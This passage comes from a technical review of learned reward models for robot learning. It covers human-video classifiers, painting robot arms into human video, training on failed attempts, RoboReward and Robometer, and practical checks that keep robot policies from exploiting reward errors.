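Some newer rewards also ignore the rest of the picture and compare only how points on the object move. *GenFlowRL* (2025) derived such a reward from five human demonstrations of each of four tasks. The reward rose steadily as a real arm performed the tasks, but the arm was following motions matched to the demonstrations, so this did not test learning or failed attempts. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports that a robot improved at a task on its own with 10 demonstrations and an hour of real-world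 training. Such rewards avoid errors from painting and filling in images, but point motion alone does not show a light touch or the wrong grip.

### Painting a robot arm over the human one

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the hand with a rendered robot. *H2R* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. Detect the hand and estimate the positions of its joints and the camera's parameters.
2. Calculate robot joint angles that put the gripper where the hand was.
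3. Erase the human arm and fill in the background.
4. Render the robot in that pose and paste it into the frame.

Rendering the robot into the human video requires a 3D model of the robot but no recordings of it. Unlike CycleGAN, this method cannot change an open drawer into a closed one, because it keeps the drawer's pixels from the original video except where the hand covered them.

Contact between robot and object is harder to get right. If the program pastes the whole robot on top, fingers that should be behind a cup appear in front of it. *DexStitch* (2026) builds each frame from four layers, ordered from back to front: the filled-in background, the robot fingers that the object hides, the object, and the rest of the robot. Errors in hand tracking can still leave the gripper beside the object it is supposed to hold. *Mitty* (2025), which trains a network to generate robot video directly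 from human video, had people filter its painted training examples and kept just over 6,000 pairs.

These methods supply training data for policies and their encoders. *Phantom* (2025) trains robot policies using only edited human videos. *Masquerade* (2025) uses painted clips to train a vision encoder and continues to use them while training the policy. Using the same clips without the painted robot sharply reduced success on all three of its tasks. *RoboEdit* (2026) also presents edited human video as robot training data. There appears to be no published test of painted clips for training a reward, though one may exist under another description.

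A fairly simple test would be to paint a gripper into the Something-Something clips, keep their labels and retrain the classifier. Painting flaws would appear in every clip, whatever its label, so they would do little to help the classifier tell labels apart. In AVID, by contrast, the flaws appear mostly in the positive examples. The gain in *Masquerade* is a reason to try this but not strong evidence that it would work, because a policy has to choose movements, while a reward has to separate successes from near misses. Painted clips of completed actions would not include near misses, such as a gripper slipping off a handle.

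### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends on which difference lowers the score and on what robot data the engineer can get.

| Remedy | Gap it suits | Robot data needed for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move the robot's camera, or film the human clip from its position | Viewpoint | None |
| Use human clips from more varied scenes | Scene | None beyond what the reward already uses |
| Add robot clips | Arm, and partly viewpoint and scene | About 20 labelled clips per task |
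| Translate the video | Arm, when both videos share a scene and viewpoint | Thousands of frames of random motion |
| Erase the hand and robot | Arm, when the object's motion defines the task | None in simulation; some frames with the robot marked on a real one |
| Paint a robot over the hand | Arm, including tasks that depend on contact | None, but a 3D model of the robot |

None of the edits corrects a bad viewpoint. Erasing doesn't change the camera angle, painting renders the robot from the human video's camera, and translation works best when the two views already match. Filming a new human clip from the robot's camera, in the robot's scene, removes the differences in both viewpoint and scene. This works for DVD or WHIRL, which compare the robot's video with a human clip. A class score doesn't use a human clip for comparison, so the engineer has to move the robot's camera towards the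 angles common in the training videos.

Erasing is the best edit to try first on the arm, because WHIRL provides direct evidence that it helps a reward on a real robot. Before training a robot with the new reward, the engineer can score recorded successes and failures with the original classifier, then erase the arm from the recordings and score them again with a classifier retrained on human clips edited the same way. If successes outrank failures more often after the edit, the arm was probably part of the problem. If they don't, and the task doesn't depend on the grip, painting a better arm is unlikely to help either.

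## Telling finished tasks from failed attempts

Even a reward function that works as well for a gripper as for a hand can reward a failed attempt. For example, a gripper might sweep towards an open drawer, pass just in front of it and stop beside the cabinet. The movement resembles closing, so an action classifier may well label it "closing something" even though the drawer is still open. The robot needs a reward that depends on whether the drawer is shut.

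### Why human clips teach resemblance

People rarely upload videos of failed attempts. Something-Something shows completed actions, except under its "pretending" labels and a few labels for attempts that go wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on such videos can tell closing a drawer from opening one, but can miss that a robot left the drawer partly open or accidentally reopened it.

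Suppose the training data contains 1,000 clips of people closing drawers and 1,000 of people opening them. In every closing clip, the hand moves towards the cabinet and the drawer ends up shut. In every opening clip, the hand moves away and the drawer ends up open. A network could label all 2,000 clips correctly by tracking only the hand or only the drawer. The training loss would not favour either approach, but only the hand-tracking network would give the sweeping gripper a high score. Adding 200 clips of a hand sweeping past an open drawer, labelled as failures, would favour the drawer-tracking network, because the hand-tracking network would get all 200 wrong.

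*Detecting the Moment of Completion* (Heidarivincheh, Mirmehdi and Damen, 2017) tested whether failed attempts are useful training data, using 414 recordings of people performing six actions, such as switching off a light, opening something and drinking. Some recordings showed the action completed and others did not. The models had to label each frame as before or after the moment of completion. Training one of them only on complete recordings made it slightly better on complete test recordings but clearly worse on incomplete ones, where it tended to report a completion that never happened.

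The complete recordings already contained plenty of frames from before completion, correctly labelled "not done yet". The model had therefore learned from unfinished actions, but only ones that a person was about to finish. These frames evidently don't replace clips that end in failure.

Small changes were also hard to detect. Even with incomplete recordings in the training data, the same model found only 36% of the post-completion frames for opening, but all of them for switching off a light. Heidarivincheh and colleagues suggest that opening changes the scene too little. The last centimetre of a closing drawer changes the scene even less.

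### What a small error rate does

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and 5 succeed. The reward accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, which sounds reasonably accurate. It then accepts 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures on average, so only 4.5 of the 14 accepted attempts, or 32%, are real. In general, if s is the success rate, t the share of successes that the reward accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, the real share of accepted attempts is

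$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t+(1-s)\,f}$$

With the same reward and a robot that succeeds half the time, 90% of the accepted attempts are real successes. The reward is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the robot depends on it most. To reach 90% with a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, the reward could accept only about 0.5% of failures.

A stricter threshold helps. If the reward accepted just 60% of successes but only 1% of failures, 76% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. *VLAW* (2026) took this approach with a vision-language model whose yes-or-no answers passed too many failed robot attempts. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

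Missing some successes is usually worth it to avoid rewarding failures. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a simulated arm to reach a target while randomly flipping some of its rewards. The arm still learned when they withheld the reward from a very large share of successes, but its performance fell sharply as they rewarded more failures. This is partly because failures are so common early in training. In the example above, withholding the reward from half of the successes removes 2.5 rewards, while rewarding a tenth of the failures adds 9.5.

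### How training finds the errors

Randomly flipping success and failure labels is a mild test of whether a robot can learn despite classifier errors, because random flips don't reward any particular failure consistently. A video model makes the same mistake each time it receives the same kind of clip, so a robot can learn to repeat a failed attempt that the model labels a success.

Take the 100 attempts again. Suppose 5 close the drawer, 10 sweep past it and 85 do something else. The reward accepts 90% of the closings, 95% of the sweeps and none of the rest. It still accepts 10% of failures overall. Now let the robot learn in the simplest possible way, by repeating each kind of motion in proportion to how often it was accepted in the previous round:

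| Rounds of learning | Closes the drawer | Sweeps past it | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | 23% | 77% | 94% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 94% |
| 50 | 3% | 97% | 95% |

The success rate jumps at first, because both motions earn more reward than anything else the robot does. Then it falls below where it started, while the average reward keeps rising slowly. The share of failures that the reward wrongly accepts is 10% before training and 95% from the first round onwards, because sweeping is the only failure left. If the reward had instead accepted 95% of closings and 90% of sweeps, the robot would eventually have settled on closing. This difference determines which motion the robot learns, but a test on random attempts could miss it.

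*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation for why robots exploit a classifier that judges success from images. The policy learns to produce high-scoring images, including kinds the classifier never trained on, so nearly all the harmful errors are false positives. In the paper's method, the robot periodically shows a person the highest-scoring image since the last question and asks whether it shows success. The labeled image then becomes a training example for the classifier. This worked better than asking about the images on which the classifier was most uncertain. A real robot arm learned tasks including placing books on a shelf and draping cloth over an object, with 25 to 75 questions and one to four hours of practice per run.

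Luo and colleagues found that training a robot on scores from Robometer, a reward model that had learned from robot video, raised the number of successes on a drawer task but also the number of attempts in which the robot acted on the wrong object. In five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training on the simulator's true reward raised only the number of successes.

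### Adapt2Reward

Yang and colleagues address this problem by adding failed robot attempts to the training data for their reward function, Adapt2Reward. They started with Singularity, a video-language model trained on human data, and fine-tuned it on Something-Something with captions that name the objects, such as "opening drawer" instead of "opening something". They then trained it on a mixture of human clips, successful robot clips and failed robot clips.

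The method relies on learned prompts. A learned prompt is a short series of vectors that goes in front of the words of an instruction, and training adjusts these vectors as it would any other weights. One prompt marks an instruction as belonging to robot video, which lets the model treat "closing drawer" slightly differently for a gripper and a hand. Other prompts stand for ways of failing:

1. The video encoder turns every failed clip of a task into a vector.
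2. A clustering algorithm, spherical K-means, sorts the vectors into three groups by direction.
3. Each group gets its own failure prompt. Placed before the instruction, the prompt forms a failure text, roughly "closing drawer, failed in the second way".
4. Training moves each failed clip towards the failure text of its group, and away from the plain instruction and the other failure texts. It moves successful clips towards the plain instruction and away from all three failure texts.
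5. After each pass through the data, the algorithm sorts the failures again.

Nobody has to label the causes of failure. In the drawer-closing task, one group mostly contained robots that wandered without touching the drawer, another contained robots that closed and then reopened it, and the third contained robots that lined up with it but never finished closing it.

For a successful clip with vector v and instruction vector t, the loss is

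$$-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}e^{v\cdot t^f_k/\tau}}$$

where the $t_j$ are the instructions in the batch, the $t^f_k$ are the three failure texts and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores. (The paper prints the fraction without −log, which must be a slip, since minimising the fraction would drive clips away from their own instructions.)

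Suppose a clip of a closing drawer has a scaled similarity of 4 to "closing drawer" and 2 to "opening drawer", the only other instruction in the batch. Without failure texts, the correct instruction has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, leaving little to learn. Adding the three failure texts, with similarities of 3.8, 3.5 and 3, lowers the probability to 0.34 and raises the loss to 1.07. To reduce this loss, the model has to distinguish a finished closing from an unfinished one.

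Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method, training the model to output 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it generalized less well. They argue that such a model can learn to give high scores to the successes it was trained on and low scores to everything else. Grouping the failures should help the model on other tasks, since a gripper that stops short of a faucet looks much like one that stops short of a drawer. However, the failure prompts belong to particular tasks, so a new instruction has none. What the model learned about failure can help with a new instruction only through the video encoder, which all tasks share.

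#### Data and results

Yang and colleagues used 500 successful and 500 failed robot clips from 12 tasks in the Concept2Robot simulator. They also give the figure as 500 clips per task, so the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 12,000. They collected the clips by training a policy for each task on a hand-written success check. Adapt2Reward therefore still needs such checks, but it uses 12 of them to help produce rewards for 68 tasks. It matched the hand-written rewards on most of those tasks and handled unfamiliar objects better than the class score did. Policies trained on Adapt2Reward pushed a cup from left to right 99% of the time and moved a box down 100% of the time, compared with 88% and 84% for policies trained on the class score.

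Adapt2Reward used 280 successes and 280 failures per task in DVD's version of Meta-World, with the failures drawn from random motions and near-successes. When trained on robot clips of the four target tasks, it beat the best of DVD, LIV and the class score by an average of more than 28 percentage points across the four scenes. LIV, the reward built on still images, was trained on the same successful clips.

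#### How much of the gain comes from failures?

These leads don't isolate the effect of failure data, because Adapt2Reward also differs from its rivals in its base model and its losses. Adding LIV to the earlier comparison on four new tasks is more informative. The average success rates in percent were:

| Reward | Trained on failures | Robot clips only | With 6 human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | No | 19 | 32 |
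| LIV | No | 28 | 39 |
| Adapt2Reward | Yes | 30 | 69 |

When trained only on robot clips, Adapt2Reward beats LIV by just two points, even though it learned from failures and LIV did not. Failures from three tasks alone apparently do little to help with other tasks. The lead becomes large only when human clips are added to the training. Yang and colleagues think the human clips prevent overfitting and help the model keep what it already knew. This is plausible, because the model would otherwise train on three tasks in one scene.

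Training on failures may still account for much of the 69%. Yang and colleagues trained a version without failure data and report that including failures improved generalization substantially, though they show the size of the effect only in a graph. If they put nothing in place of the failures, that version also had half as many robot clips. The number of clips matters, since increasing it from 100 to 560 helped considerably, though increasing it from 560 to 1,000 helped little. A cleaner comparison would replace the failures with an equal number of extra successes, both with and without human clips.

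Training the model on both random failures and near-misses worked better than using either kind alone. Random failures teach it the easy task of rejecting a robot that ignores the drawer, but a policy that has started to learn will mostly produce near-misses.

### PROGRESSOR

Another remedy, *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs no failed attempts in advance. It trains a model to estimate how much of a task is complete, then lowers the model's estimates for images from the robot's own practice.

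The model takes three images: the start of the task, the current moment and the goal. It learns from successful videos without labels, because the order of the frames supplies the answer. If the start is frame i, the goal is frame g and the current image is frame j, the correct progress is

$$\delta=\frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

Frame 160 is 60/200, or 0.3, of the way from frame 100 to frame 300. The model predicts this progress as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so σ can reflect uncertainty when a video pauses or repeats itself. The reward is μ − 0.4H, where H is the entropy of the Gaussian, a measure of its spread. If σ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the reward falls by 0.4 log 4, or about 0.55, which is more than the robot would gain by completing half of the task.

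A model trained only on successes can give high progress estimates to images that appear in no demonstration. Ayalew and colleagues therefore keep training the model while the robot practises. For images from the robot's attempts, they set the new target to 0.9 times the current estimate, a step they call push-back. An estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and ten full updates would lower it to 0.28 if nothing opposed them. The model also keeps training on the demonstrations, which pulls the estimates for familiar images back towards their correct values.

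The balance between the two is easy to work out for a flexible model. Suppose demonstrations and robot attempts contain near-identical images, and a share w of these images comes from the robot. The estimate settles where the two pulls cancel:

$$(1-w)(\mu-\delta)+w(\mu-0.9\mu)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu=\delta\,\frac{1-w}{1-0.9w}$$

When w is 1, meaning that no demonstration contains such an image, the estimate goes to zero, as it should for a gripper beside the wrong cabinet. When w is 0.5, the estimate is 91% of the correct value. But push-back penalises whatever the robot does often, whether or not it fails. A robot that has learned the task produces many images of success, and if w reaches 0.9, the estimate falls to 53% of the correct value.

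Ayalew and colleagues tested the reward on six Meta-World tasks, with 100 scripted robot demonstrations of each and five training runs. On the reaching task, the robot often succeeded after 10% of the training, but its performance then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back, and the researchers suspect that the method penalised the robot even when it behaved much like the expert.

On the other tasks, push-back mostly helped, especially with opening a door and hammering. For opening a drawer and hammering, the robot needed only 10% of the training to outperform the five rival methods. Nearly all the rivals failed completely at opening the door and inserting a peg. Even without push-back, PROGRESSOR beat all of them at opening a drawer and reaching.

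#### Human kitchen video

For the real robot, Ayalew and colleagues trained the model on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person cooking videos. They sometimes replaced the current image with one from another video and set its progress to −1. For each of four tasks, they recorded 20 successes and 20 failures, such as attempts in which the gripper missed the drawer handle by a few centimetres. They then froze the model and trained a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the model assigned a high reward.

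Over 20 trials per task, PROGRESSOR had the highest average success rate. GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress from shuffled frames, did about as well at closing the drawer and moving a cup, but much worse at opening the drawer and pushing a block. In the block task, PROGRESSOR's estimates also separated successes from failures most clearly. This is good evidence that human video can help a robot discount failed demonstrations.

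The experiments with push-back do not show that it makes a human-video reward safe to optimise. The robot that practised with push-back used a reward trained on robot demonstrations from its own simulator. The reward trained on human video was never tested with a robot that could search for the reward's errors. *ProgAgent* (2026) keeps the same progress estimate and pushes predictions for the robot's own attempts towards zero with a high variance, but it too describes its training data as expert videos.

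A high progress score also doesn't show that a task is finished. Every successful demonstration of closing a drawer includes a moment when the drawer is almost shut, so the model correctly gives that image a progress score of perhaps 0.95. A robot that stops there gets 95% of the maximum score for a task it didn't finish. *Dream2Reward* (2026) reports this problem in other progress rewards. Many failed attempts on a real robot reached a late stage before the robot dropped the object or stalled, and the progress scores often stayed high afterwards.

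### Checks before trusting a reward

The most useful check is to score near-misses. An engineer can record a robot leaving a drawer slightly open, sweeping past it, or closing it and letting it spring back, then compare the scores with those of real successes in the same scene. The recordings should also include attempts that put an object in the wrong place. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), vision-language models notice a dropped object far more often than a wrong destination.

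A small test set can expose a bad reward, but passing it doesn't show that the reward is good. If the reward accepts none of n failed clips, its true error rate on such clips could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. With 100 clips, that limit is 3%. At that error rate, if a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only 61% of the attempts the reward accepts could be real successes. Ruling out error rates above 0.5% takes about 600 failed clips with none accepted.

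Playing successful clips backwards tests whether the reward depends on the direction of the action. A clip of a drawer being closed shows it opening when reversed, so its score should drop sharply. The choice of video encoder affects how likely a reward is to pass. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between encoders' features for original and reversed Something-Something clips, and found 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, 0.62 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism. Lower values mean the features change more with direction. A reward that passes this test can still fail on near-misses, because they may differ from a success only in the last few frames, while a reversed clip differs throughout.

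A clip of a motionless robot should receive almost no reward, whether the drawer is open or already shut. This matters most when the robot collects rewards at every step. If progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 steps and the episode then ends, the total reward is 10.5. A robot that stops at 0.6 and waits for 100 steps collects 60 from the waiting alone. *Robometer* (2026) shows that its progress estimate levels off when a robot stalls, which is correct, but the robot would still have an incentive to wait.

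These clips cannot cover everything a robot will try, so the engineer also needs to measure success during training. At regular intervals, the robot makes a batch of test attempts, and the engineer plots the success rate next to the average reward. In the sweeping example, the reward curve alone would look excellent from the first round to the fiftieth. With 100 attempts per check, a fall in success from 32% to 23% could easily be chance, so a steady decline over several checks is a better warning than a single drop.

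If a real robot has no sensor to confirm that a task is finished, a person can watch two small samples of attempts at each check. A random sample of the attempts the classifier accepted gives an estimate of how many actually finished the task. The highest-scoring attempts are the most likely to show a new way of earning reward without finishing it. If the success rate falls while the reward rises, the engineer should stop training, add the high-scoring failures to the classifier's training data, and resume from the last policy whose success rate was still improving.

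## Choosing between a human-video classifier and a reward model trained on robot video

A group without robot data can still use a reward model trained on robot video. As of late 2026, other people have collected a great many robot clips, and two research teams have released reward models trained on robot attempts. Anyone can run these models on a video and a written instruction. The usual argument for human video, that robot clips are expensive to collect, therefore doesn't rule them out, and the group should choose by how well each reward works.

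### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to score a whole robot attempt by its final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change towards the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
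| 5 | Every requirement met |

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, whose demonstrations nearly all succeed, so the researchers made failures out of successes. They paired some videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial failure at putting the pepper on the shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut some videos short while keeping the original instruction. They then used a vision-language model to check each example and discard those whose score didn't fit the scale. The training set has 45,072 examples, including real attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored robots running various policies. People checked all 2,831 examples in the test set, but not the training set.

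Neither changing the instruction nor shortening a video of a success produces an example of a gripper sweeping past an open drawer. Changing the instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, much as DVD's non-matching clips do. A shortened video of a success shows a robot that was about to finish, and Heidarivincheh and colleagues found that such footage doesn't replace real failures. The real failures in the training set come from RoboArena, which uses only one type of robot.

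The researchers measured the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. They also retrained the smaller of their two models, which has 4 billion parameters, without some of the artificial failures:

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

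Training on artificial failures made no real difference on RoboArena, where the test failures are natural. It helped only on the rest of the benchmark, whose failures come from the same two methods as those in the training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs the artificial failures, and they believe these help with other robots and scenes. That may be true, or the artificial failures may mostly help the model recognise more artificial failures.

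The larger, 8-billion-parameter model has an error of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models tested. Its lead over GPT-5 mini is small, and newer general models may now do better. Its error also varies by robot, reaching 1.39 on clips of one two-armed robot.

#### Effect on robot learning

On a real WidowX arm, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

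| Reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward clearly helped on both tasks. With so few trials, the 25-point gap between RoboReward and the person's rewards on the toy task could be due to chance. Even if the two were equally good, a gap that wide would appear about a fifth of the time.

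A reward can work well without intermediate scores, as the person's scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure show. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because learned yes-or-no rewards did worse than learned progress scores in their simulations. The true yes-or-no reward also did well in those simulations, which suggests that the problem was errors in the learned reward, not a lack of detail. An error does more harm when the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

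### Robometer

Successful demonstrations are easy to label with progress, as in PROGRESSOR, but failed attempts are harder. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and reaches for it again, the right progress label for each frame is unclear, but a successful attempt at the same task is still better. *Robometer* therefore combines progress labels with comparisons between attempts.

Given one video, the model estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame. Given two videos, it also estimates the probability that the first shows the task done better. The training loss adds the cross-entropy loss for this comparison to the losses for progress and success.

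The comparisons need no new human labels. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them. The rest pair a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, as in *ReWiND*.

The researchers tested the ranking on attempts of differing quality at the same task. Their ranking score is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.64 means about 82% of pairs are in the correct order if there are no ties. The gap is the average final progress score of successful attempts minus that of failed ones.

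| Training | Ranking, simulation | Gap, simulation | Ranking, new real scenes | Gap, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons help even when the data contains no failed attempts. Much of this benefit seems to come from the reversed videos, since removing them from the full version lowered its ranking score in the new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48. Adding failed attempts helps further, but a gap of 0.32 is modest on a scale from 0 to 1, and a robot could still receive substantial reward for failing.

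RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the same ranking test. Robometer's model scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Roughly a third of Robometer's lead therefore comes from its training method and the rest from its larger dataset.

#### Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot

*Robometer* used its own reward model and RoboReward 4B to improve π0, a general robot policy, over 10,000 steps of practice. Training on the first task, putting a bowl on the table, took about 45 minutes. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward. Each result comes from 20 trials. The two-stage task is much stronger evidence of a difference between the rewards, because a gap as large as the one on the bowl task would appear by chance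 about 8% of the time.

The reward models also determined when an attempt counted as successful and should end. *Robometer* reports in its appendix that, in the bowl training, RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successful, of which 45 had failed. In many of these failures, the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, all correctly, but with so few cases, the true share of mistakes among the attempts it marks as successful could be as high as 15%. In other experiments, Luo and colleagues found that robots trained with Robometer also learned to act on the wrong object.

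The comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage. The team used the smaller version and took rewards from it throughout each attempt, although it was designed to judge the end of an attempt. But anyone who needs a reward at every step would have to use it in a similar way.

The bowl experiment also discourages the robot from stopping partway to collect progress rewards. At every step before success, the robot receives −1 plus a progress score between 0 and 1. Waiting for 100 steps at a progress of 0.6 therefore loses 40 points instead of earning 60, and the total for a step can be positive only once the model detects success.

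### Human video in Robometer's training set

Robometer's training set holds 1,059,370 video clips with instructions, from 21 types of robot and people. The only collection that shows people alone, the kitchen videos of EPIC-KITCHENS, supplies 37,030 clips, or 3.5% of the total. The researchers used these clips for comparisons but not for progress labels, because the recorded end times were too unreliable. Another 35,902 clips come from collections that show people and robots doing the same tasks. Even if all of those showed people, human video would make up less than 7% of the training set.

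None of the published ablations removes the human video, so its contribution to the finished model is unknown. The only evidence comes from early experiments mentioned in the appendix. Training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped the model predict rewards for robot clips, but training on EgoDex, another collection of first-person human video, did not. The researchers suggest that EPIC-KITCHENS helped because its kitchens are varied and cluttered. They give no figures, and even if human video helps on its own, it may not help when combined with a million robot clips.

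Qwen3-VL's general pretraining matters far more. Replacing Qwen3-VL with a smaller transformer that used only pretrained image and text features lowered the ranking score in new scenes from 0.64 to 0.01. Qwen3-VL probably learned from many pictures and videos of people, so human footage may contribute more than the 7% figure suggests, though as general visual knowledge rather than as labelled actions.

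### A classifier for a single task

A group with one task can train a small network on images from its own robot, labelled as success or failure. The camera, gripper and objects are the same in training and in use, which removes the visual domain gap. The failure images can also show the mistakes this robot makes. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a person corrected such a classifier while the robot practised. HIL-SERL, a 2024 system for training real robots, also takes its reward from a success classifier, and a person can take over the controls during practice to correct the robot.

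The classifier covers only one task in one scene, so moving the camera or replacing the object may require collecting new images. Its yes-or-no reward also gives no guidance until the robot succeeds, so the robot usually needs a few demonstrations or some human help at the start.

### Rewarding predicted object motion

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* makes the best recent case for human video, although its method doesn't classify actions. It trains a network on first-person videos of people doing one task, such as opening a microwave. The network takes an image, the positions of points on the relevant objects and the fraction of the task's time that has passed. It predicts where each point will be in the next frame.

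When the robot makes an attempt, a tracking program follows the same kind of points in its video. If $\theta_{t,i}$ is the angle between the predicted and actual movement of point i at step t, the reward is

$$r_t=\sum_i \max\big(\cos\theta_{t,i},\,0\big)$$

If ten points on the microwave door all move in the predicted direction, the robot receives a reward of 10. It receives 5 if they are all off by 60 degrees and 0 if they all move in the opposite direction. The gripper's appearance has little effect because the reward depends only on the objects' motion.

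This also avoids a weakness of rewards that estimate the time remaining in a human video. If a person pauses for five seconds halfway through, every earlier frame appears five seconds further from the goal. With predicted motion, the pause affects only the frames in which it happens.

However, the formula doesn't account for how far the points move or penalise motion in the wrong direction. A robot that swung the door back and forth could earn reward on each outward swing and lose nothing on the return. The prediction changes with the image and the time, which may limit this problem, but a separate check of the final state would be safer. The researchers suggest combining their reward with one like RoboReward, which would judge the final result.

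They report that their reward matched or outperformed earlier methods in simulation and on a real robot. The main method they compared it with, VIP, also learned from first-person human video, so that comparison tests how to use human video, not whether to prefer it to robot video. Comparing predicted motion with RoboReward for teaching a robot to open a microwave wouldn't settle the question either. It would cover only one task, and predicted motion would give feedback at every step while RoboReward would give a single score at the end. If predicted motion did better, the more frequent feedback could be the reason. A fairer test would train the same motion predictor once on human video and once on robot video, then compare the two on many tasks.

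The reward learns only from people, but the method still needs some robot data, because the robot starts from ten demonstrations of the task.

### Where the older methods stand

Research on reward models has largely moved on from action classifiers and same-task discriminators. Lee and colleagues mention Concept2Robot and DVD among the early work on learned robot rewards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* covers 114 methods but includes only those that use CLIP or a later general-purpose model, so it excludes the original Concept2Robot and DVD networks. It does include later methods that use human video, such as Adapt2Reward and PROGRESSOR, as well as Video-Language Critic, which was trained on robot data.

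The survey's definition excludes the older methods, but that doesn't show that they perform worse. The survey also tests 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, but none is an action classifier or a same-task discriminator. A direct comparison on the same clips would be more informative, and it would take little compute because the older networks are small.

The survey's results also give reason for caution about the newer models. One test checks, second by second, whether a model's score rises when the robot makes progress and falls when it loses progress.

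| Model | Rises detected | Falls detected |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 26% | 4% |
| Robometer | 87% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images at a time | 92% | 36% |

Judging from the published accuracies, about 90% of the changes in these videos are increases. A score that always increased over time would therefore be right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for Robometer and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but it would miss every decrease. RoboReward does badly here because its five levels are too coarse to register most changes.

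The models are better at scoring finished attempts. The tenth of attempts that RoboReward or Robometer scored highest included about twice as many full completions as a random selection of the same size. Both are therefore more trustworthy for choosing between recordings than for rewarding each moment of practice. None of the 27 models can flag recordings that don't show enough to judge the attempt.

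### The options side by side

| Reward | What the group supplies | Tasks | When the reward arrives | New scenes | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept2Robot's class score | Nothing | Actions on the label list | Once, at the end | Much worse with extra objects | Few |
| DVD | A human clip per task, and robot clips of some tasks | Actions that a human clip can show | Once per clip | Worse with a new camera or layout | Few |
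| RoboReward | Nothing | Short tasks with a written instruction | Once, at the end | Accuracy varies by robot and scene | Mostly artificial |
| Robometer | Nothing | Tasks with a written instruction | Every frame | Ranks attempts fairly well | Many real, some artificial |
| Predicted object motion | Human videos of the task and ten robot demonstrations | One per trained model | Every step | Less affected by the arm's appearance | None needed |
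| Single-task classifier | Labelled images from its own robot | One | When the task is done | May need new images | The robot's own |

"Nothing" refers to training data. Every group still needs recordings to check its reward, and a policy may need demonstrations whichever reward it uses.

### Two groups

Robometer is the best place to start for a group with a robot arm, no recordings and forty coarse tasks, such as closing drawers and pushing boxes, because it takes a written instruction and can reward every step. Before training, the group should record about five successes and ten failures for each task, with a person steering the arm. At a minute each, the 600 recordings would take ten hours, much less than the 75 hours that Chen and colleagues spent collecting data for DVD's video model in one real scene.

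Each task then has 50 pairs of a success and a failure. The group can score the recordings with Robometer, and with an action classifier where one of its labels fits the task. Suppose the success scores higher in at least 45 of the 50 pairs for 28 tasks. Those tasks can go ahead, with regular checks of the true success rate. For the other 12, the group should try a better camera position or a more detailed instruction, which made Robometer's progress estimates steadier in a coffee-making example.

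If that fails, the group can fine-tune Robometer on its recordings. *Robometer* reports that the ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 after fine-tuning on about 11,000 recordings of successes and failures. Six hundred recordings may not be enough, and the group would need new recordings to test the result.

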